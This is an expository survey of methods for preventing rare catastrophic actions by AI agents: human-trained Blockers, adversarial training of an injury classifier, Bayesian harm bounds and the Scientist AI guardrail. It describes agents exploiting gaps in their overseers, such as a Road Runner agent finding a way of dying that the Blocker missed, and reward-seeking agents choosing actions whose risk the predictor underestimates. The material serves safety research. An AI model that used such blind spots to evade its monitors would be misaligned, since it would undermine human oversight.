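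The selection effect occurred in Road Runner. An agent that dies at the right moment can repeat part of the first level, where it scores more points than on the second. An early version of the Blocker kept deaths very low for 16 million frames. Then the agent found a way of dying that the Blocker did not recognize, and the death rate climbed almost to the level without oversight. A test during the first 15 million frames would have missed the problem. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labeled frames and retrained the Blocker, which reduced the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, still 100 deaths per million frames.

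The Blocker also has to stay in place permanently. After mastering the game, the Pong agent still attempted about one catastrophe every 80 episodes. Its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. The attempts became rarer only when the researchers stopped the network from learning, so the likely cause is the same forgetting that affects critics.

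### The cost of labeling rare catastrophes

The time a person needs to train the Blocker is

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempted catastrophe × 120 examples, or a little over four hours. Attempts were common because the agent was early in training. Once it had learned to avoid catastrophes, attempts fell to about one in 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples from such an agent would take 110 days, even for a rule as simple as keeping a paddle away from the bottom of the screen. With a robot that attempts one fatal step in every 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, it would take 30 years.

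A safer agent makes its overseer harder to train because it attempts fewer catastrophes for the overseer to learn from. Saunders and colleagues note that agents that learn faster can increase labeling time, since they stop attempting catastrophes sooner. They suggest looking for catastrophes deliberately, for example with an agent that explores aggressively early on, while a person is still there to block it.

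All three games used catastrophes that the agent could avoid at the last moment. A car needs time to stop, so the warning must come earlier. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) use a learned model to simulate the next several steps before every action, and an ensemble of four Blockers scores each simulated step. If the highest average score exceeds the threshold, a planner chooses a different action. On five simulated control tasks, this method learned faster and had fewer catastrophes than the alternatives, which included a version of the earlier method.

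Xu and colleagues average the four Blockers' scores, so a warning of 0.9 from one Blocker becomes 0.225 if the others output 0. The method also gives the agent a bonus for exploring where its model is uncertain, and reduces this bonus where the Blockers predict danger. If a hazard is missing from the Blockers' training data and they all output 0, the agent gets the full bonus for approaching it.

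### Filtering injuries out of stories

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) measured how reliable a text classifier can become when a single miss counts as a catastrophe. A language model received three sentences of a story and had to add a fourth in which nobody got hurt. A classifier scored each continuation, and the system rejected any that scored above a threshold until one passed.

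The classifier learned from 166,210 labeled examples, about a tenth of which contained an injury. The system rejected anything that scored above about 0.002, the strictest threshold that did not noticeably reduce the quality of the stories. On a new test set of 100,033 examples, the final classifier missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries and rejected 24.5% of the harmless continuations. Three other versions missed 2 or 3 injuries and had similar false-alarm rates.

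This is a very good result for the task. Readers liked the filtered continuations about as much as the unfiltered ones, because the language model could always write another sentence. An agent carrying out a particular instruction, or a robot that has to cross a particular room, may have no equally good alternative when the predictor blocks a quarter of its harmless actions. The base rate of injuries was also fairly high, at 2.4%, so about one in 11 rejected continuations contained an injury. If only 1 continuation in 10,000 contained an injury, the same classifier would produce about 2,450 false alarms for each correct rejection.

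Even with 100,000 examples, the miss rate is uncertain, because two misses out of 2,447 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.01% to 0.3%. Measuring it to within 10% would take about 100 misses, which would require about five million labeled examples at this base rate. Ziegler and colleagues suggest using splitting methods for such measurements.

They also used adversarial training, paying people to search for injuries that the classifier would miss and adding those examples to its training data. With software that helped them search, people needed 13 minutes on average to find a miss by the original classifier and 26 minutes for the final one. Without the software, the time rose from 20 to 44 minutes. The ordinary test did not show this improvement, since both classifiers missed two injuries. It also gave little indication of how the final classifier would perform against a determined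 search. The final classifier missed fewer than one injury in 1,000 on random examples, but people using the software could find a miss in under half an hour on average. Many of the remaining misses were borderline or only implied an injury, although the researchers found more blatant ones when they searched themselves.

### Learning from hypothetical catastrophes

The people who labeled these stories did not have to witness an injury, because they could recognize one from a description. A theoretical proposal applies the same idea to agents. If a judge can recognize a catastrophe in a description, the agent can learn from catastrophes that never happen. The proposal has three premises:

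- During training, a judge can examine any sequence of observations and actions, real or invented, and decide whether the agent made a catastrophic decision.
- The judge counts only sequences whose observations could plausibly occur.
- At least one policy never makes a catastrophic decision, whatever the environment does.

The third premise fails if the judge looks only at outcomes, because an environment could always produce a disaster whatever the agent does, so the judge has to evaluate decisions. Judging decisions also helps a lot when harm is rare. When the four-state robot walks on from state 4, it falls only one time in ten, but a judge can label every such decision as dangerous. Ten invented examples then provide ten positive labels, while ten real attempts would provide one on average.

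Before each real episode, the training procedure searches all possible environments for one where the agent makes a catastrophic decision. If it finds one, it adds the example to the agent's training data with a penalty and searches again. If the agent learns well, this process ends after a limited number of examples, and the agent then never makes a catastrophic decision in any environment. The search is difficult because even 10 possible observations at each of 100 steps give 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences.

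A practical version replaces the full search with an adversary, a second model that earns rewards for inventing situations where the agent fails. Training continues until the adversary has failed to find such a situation a set number of times in a row. The agent is then safe only if the adversary exposes failures at least as well as real-world use would. For the injury classifier, people played the adversary, and the researchers' own more successful searches suggest that those people missed some serious failures. The judge could also miss failures, because a capable system might take actions whose harm a person cannot see, so the judge would need help from trustworthy AI systems.

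A simplified version of the problem makes it possible to calculate how many examples the agent needs. A learner can choose among K complete policies and may try each one in a practice phase where catastrophes do no damage. It then has to commit to one policy. A policy's score on an example is its reward, minus 1/τ if it causes a catastrophe, where τ is roughly the probability of catastrophe that the designer will tolerate. If rewards are at most b, a standard method finds a policy within ε of the best score, with probability 1 − δ, after a number of trials proportional to

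K · (b + 1/τ)² · ln(1/δ)/ε²

For τ = 0.0001, the term 1/τ is 10,000, and squaring it makes the number enormous. The alternative is importance sampling from a guess about which situations lead to catastrophes. Suppose the guess never underestimates the probability of a dangerous situation by more than a factor of a. The learner can then cap the penalty at a(ε + b), and the number of trials is proportional to

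K · (b + a(ε + b))² · ln(1/δ)/ε²

With b = 1, ε = 0.1 and a = 10, the squared term drops from about 100 million to 144. Part of this gain comes from a loose bound for the standard method, which should need a number of trials that grows with 1/τ rather than 1/τ², but the saving is still large with a tighter bound.

The result requires that the learner know how often each situation will occur in actual use, and that at least one policy carry no risk. It also depends heavily on the guess. If the guess gives only 0.1% probability to a kind of catastrophe that makes up half of a policy's catastrophes, a is at least 500 and the squared term rises from 144 to about 300,000. If the guess gives a dangerous situation zero probability, no value of a is large enough. The guess has to meet the condition on a for every policy, including those the learner has barely tried.

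### A bound from the most worrying plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) try to bound the probability of harm without any examples of it. They compare the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories of the world that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. The committee's average estimate of harm may be too low, but its highest estimate is at least as high as the correct member's.

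Some theories fit the data better than others, so the method considers only the plausible ones. The data turn each theory's prior probability into a posterior probability. A theory counts as plausible if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all theories that are more probable. If

α < δ · (prior probability of the true theory)

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest estimate among the plausible theories. This holds for every action and at every time, even if the agent's behavior keeps changing the data it collects. For independent data there is also a simpler version, which uses the theory with the highest product of posterior and predicted harm. That version holds only after enough data, and the theorem does not specify how much is enough.

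The bound assumes that the true theory is among those considered and has a prior above zero. The predictor must also calculate the posteriors correctly and find the most worrying plausible theory. Each theory must assign a probability to harm, which requires a definition of harm.

For example, suppose there are two theories about the robot's state 4. One has a prior of 0.99 and implies the robot never falls from there. The other has a prior of 0.01 and gives a 10% chance of a fall. In 1,000 episodes, the robot visits state 4 once and does not fall. Averaging the two theories gives a risk of about 0.0009, which is far too low if the second theory is true. With δ = 0.05 and α = 0.0004, the second theory is still plausible, so the guardrail uses a risk of 0.1. This method can warn of danger before anything has gone wrong, unlike an ensemble of critics that all learned from zeros.

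The second theory remains plausible until the robot has made 31 safe visits. By the rule of three, it also takes about 30 safe visits to show that a risk is at most 10%. The Bayesian bound therefore still needs data, but it has the advantage that a theory can connect different situations, so evidence about slippery floors in one room can count in another. If no theory on the list includes a fall from state 4, the bound is 0 from the start.

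If the true theory has a very small prior, α has to be so small that many other improbable theories also count as plausible, and any one of them can block an action. For a prior of one in a million, α has to be below 0.00000005 for 95% confidence.

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds in a game with ten possible actions whose average rewards the agent had to learn. A reward above a threshold caused an explosion, which ended the episode. With a very small α, the guardrail rejected nearly everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected little and explosions were common. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averages over the theories. Even a guardrail that used the true risks failed when it allowed a 10% risk per action, because 25 such actions in a row lead to an explosion 93% of the time.

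With a large α, the method still overestimated the risk of most actions, but it usually underestimated the risk of actions that were 50% likely to cause an explosion. A high share of overestimates therefore doesn't rule out underestimates for the most dangerous actions. Harm was also frequent in this game, so the results provide little evidence about risks of one in 10,000.

The open problems listed in the paper include excessive caution, the computation needed to calculate posteriors, and errors in a learned predictor that an acting agent might exploit. The theorem also doesn't distinguish between harm that occurred and harm that was merely recorded. If a robot's fall sensor has always worked, a theory that predicts falls and one that predicts sensor readings fit the data equally well. With a small enough α, both remain plausible, so the guardrail can respond to a risk of sensor failure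 before the sensor first fails.

### The Scientist AI guardrail

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach into a design called Scientist AI. Its predictor estimates the probability that statements about the world are true. The training data separate facts from claims, so the predictor treats a text as evidence that someone made a claim, not that the claim is true. Training brings the predictor closer to the Bayesian posterior for a fixed dataset. Training never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone uses it, a restriction meant to keep the predictor from developing its own goals.

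The guardrail uses this predictor to estimate the probability of harm if the system releases an answer and if it withholds the answer. It withholds the answer if releasing it instead would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by at least α (here the guardrail's threshold). An increase in risk from 0.0001 to 0.001 raises the log-odds by 2.3, so the comparison is sensitive to changes in small probabilities.

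Log-odds are infinite at a probability of 0, so the method first raises any probability below a small number ε to ε. If ε is 0.001, it treats an action with a risk of 0.0001 the same as one with no risk. Small increases can also add up. If 100 answers each raise the log-odds by just under 0.1, together they could raise a risk of 0.0001 to about 0.69. The safety argument therefore depends on the assumption that the ideal predictor's guardrail would keep the total risk low over the whole period of use.

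The main theorem concerns predictors whose guardrail lets through too much harm. Let R be the largest share of these dangerous predictors among randomly initialized ones with about the same training loss, and let F be the largest factor by which training increases that share. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most

F · R

Bengio and colleagues expect F to be small because training does not reward harmful consequences, and R to be small because serious harm usually requires many coordinated misjudgments. In their illustrative example, a chatbot can seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 of its replies to each of them. If the errors are independent and each has a probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They acknowledge that F and R cannot be calculated directly in practice.

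If a single wrong approval is enough to cause a catastrophe, the same calculation gives 1%. When data are missing, the errors are not independent. If the dataset contains nothing about how a certain kind of conversation harms people, the predictor may underestimate the harm of all 10,000 replies for the same reason.

### Honest mistakes from missing data

The theorem does not classify such a predictor as dangerous, because harm is measured by the Bayesian posterior rather than by what actually happens, and the posterior is based on data with the same gap. The paper excludes harms from "honest but uncoordinated mistakes due to lack of data or compute." It also does not establish whether a finite dataset contains enough information to assess the hazards that matter.

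This exclusion leaves out the central problem for rare harms. A cost critic trained on data without falls estimates the risk as zero, even though it has no hidden goal. An exact Bayesian predictor can make the same mistake, depending on its prior. Suppose the robot has completed 1,000 episodes without a fall, and its true risk is 0.0001 per episode. The table shows the posterior estimate for three priors. Each prior assigns some probability to the robot being unable to fall and spreads the rest evenly over all failure rates.

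| Prior probability that the robot cannot fall | Estimated risk after 1,000 safe episodes | Compared with the true risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.001 | 10 times too high |
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | 100 times too low |
| 0.99 | 0.00000001 | 10,000 times too low |

All three estimates are honest in the paper's sense, because each follows correctly from its prior and the data. A predictor that matched any of them would have zero training loss.

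Bengio and colleagues reply that the prior should be broad and neutral, for example by covering all causal models and favoring those with short descriptions. If the data leave a harmful mechanism uncertain, the posterior includes that uncertainty and the guardrail accounts for it. Training also has to give enough weight to questions about harm. The designer should set the threshold conservatively, leave a margin for the predictor's errors, and have the system abstain when its uncertainty is high. Bengio and colleagues also require predictions about the future to use the same causal mechanisms that explain the past.

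The last requirement is probably the most helpful for rare harms. A predictor that has learned about gravity and slippery floors from other data can predict a fall that no robot has experienced, much as a world model can. The preference for short descriptions is less reassuring, because every extra bit needed to describe a theory halves its prior. A hazard that takes 20 extra bits to describe therefore starts out about a million times less probable than its absence. One fall would be enough to reverse this, but the guardrail is supposed to prevent that fall. A lower threshold helps only if the posterior still gives the hazard a noticeable probability.

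The accuracy argument also relies on the assumption that, with enough computation, the predictor becomes accurate on the questions that arise in use. When the predictor supervises an agent, these questions are about the actions the agent has chosen, and an agent that seeks reward tends to choose actions whose risk the predictor underestimates. The paper leaves the safety of agents built around the predictor to future work.

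### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

An agent can also ask for help when a situation is new to it, even if its harm predictor gives no warning. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a person could take a break while the agent is in familiar territory and return when it is about to enter a new area, such as a new room in *Montezuma's Revenge*. If the environment allows delays, the person doesn't have to be present, because the system can hold an unfamiliar action until someone has checked it.

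Suppose the four-state robot asks for help on its first 30 visits to each state. It makes 120 requests, spread over about 30,000 episodes because it rarely reaches state 4. Without help, it would fall about three times in that period, always from state 4. A person would prevent all three falls by telling it to sit down there. If the robot asked only when its critic predicted danger, it might never ask, because a critic trained on safe episodes predicts none.

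The requests also produce training data, because the person's decisions label all 30 visits to state 4 as dangerous. Letting the robot walk on would instead give about three falls and 27 safe outcomes. A classifier can learn from the person's labels, as the Blocker did, without any real catastrophes.

A mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior, as Bengio and colleagues propose, can also make an overly cautious agent less restricted. In the example with two theories, the guardrail keeps the robot from walking on in state 4, so the robot can't collect the 31 safe visits that would rule out the worrying theory. A mentor who faces the same risk could supply them. But if the worrying theory is true, the mentor will probably fall during those visits, so the demonstration has to take place where a fall does no serious damage.

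Asking for help works best when danger and unfamiliarity go together. It doesn't protect against a gust of wind that knocks the robot over once in 10,000 episodes in state 1, because the robot stops asking there after its first 30 visits. To bring the upper limit on that risk down to 0.0001, it would have to keep asking for about 30,000 visits. The robot must also recognize which situations are new. It won't ask about a wet floor if it treats it as an ordinary one, but if it treats every change in lighting as a new situation, it will ask constantly and the person will again spend nearly all their time on harmless cases.
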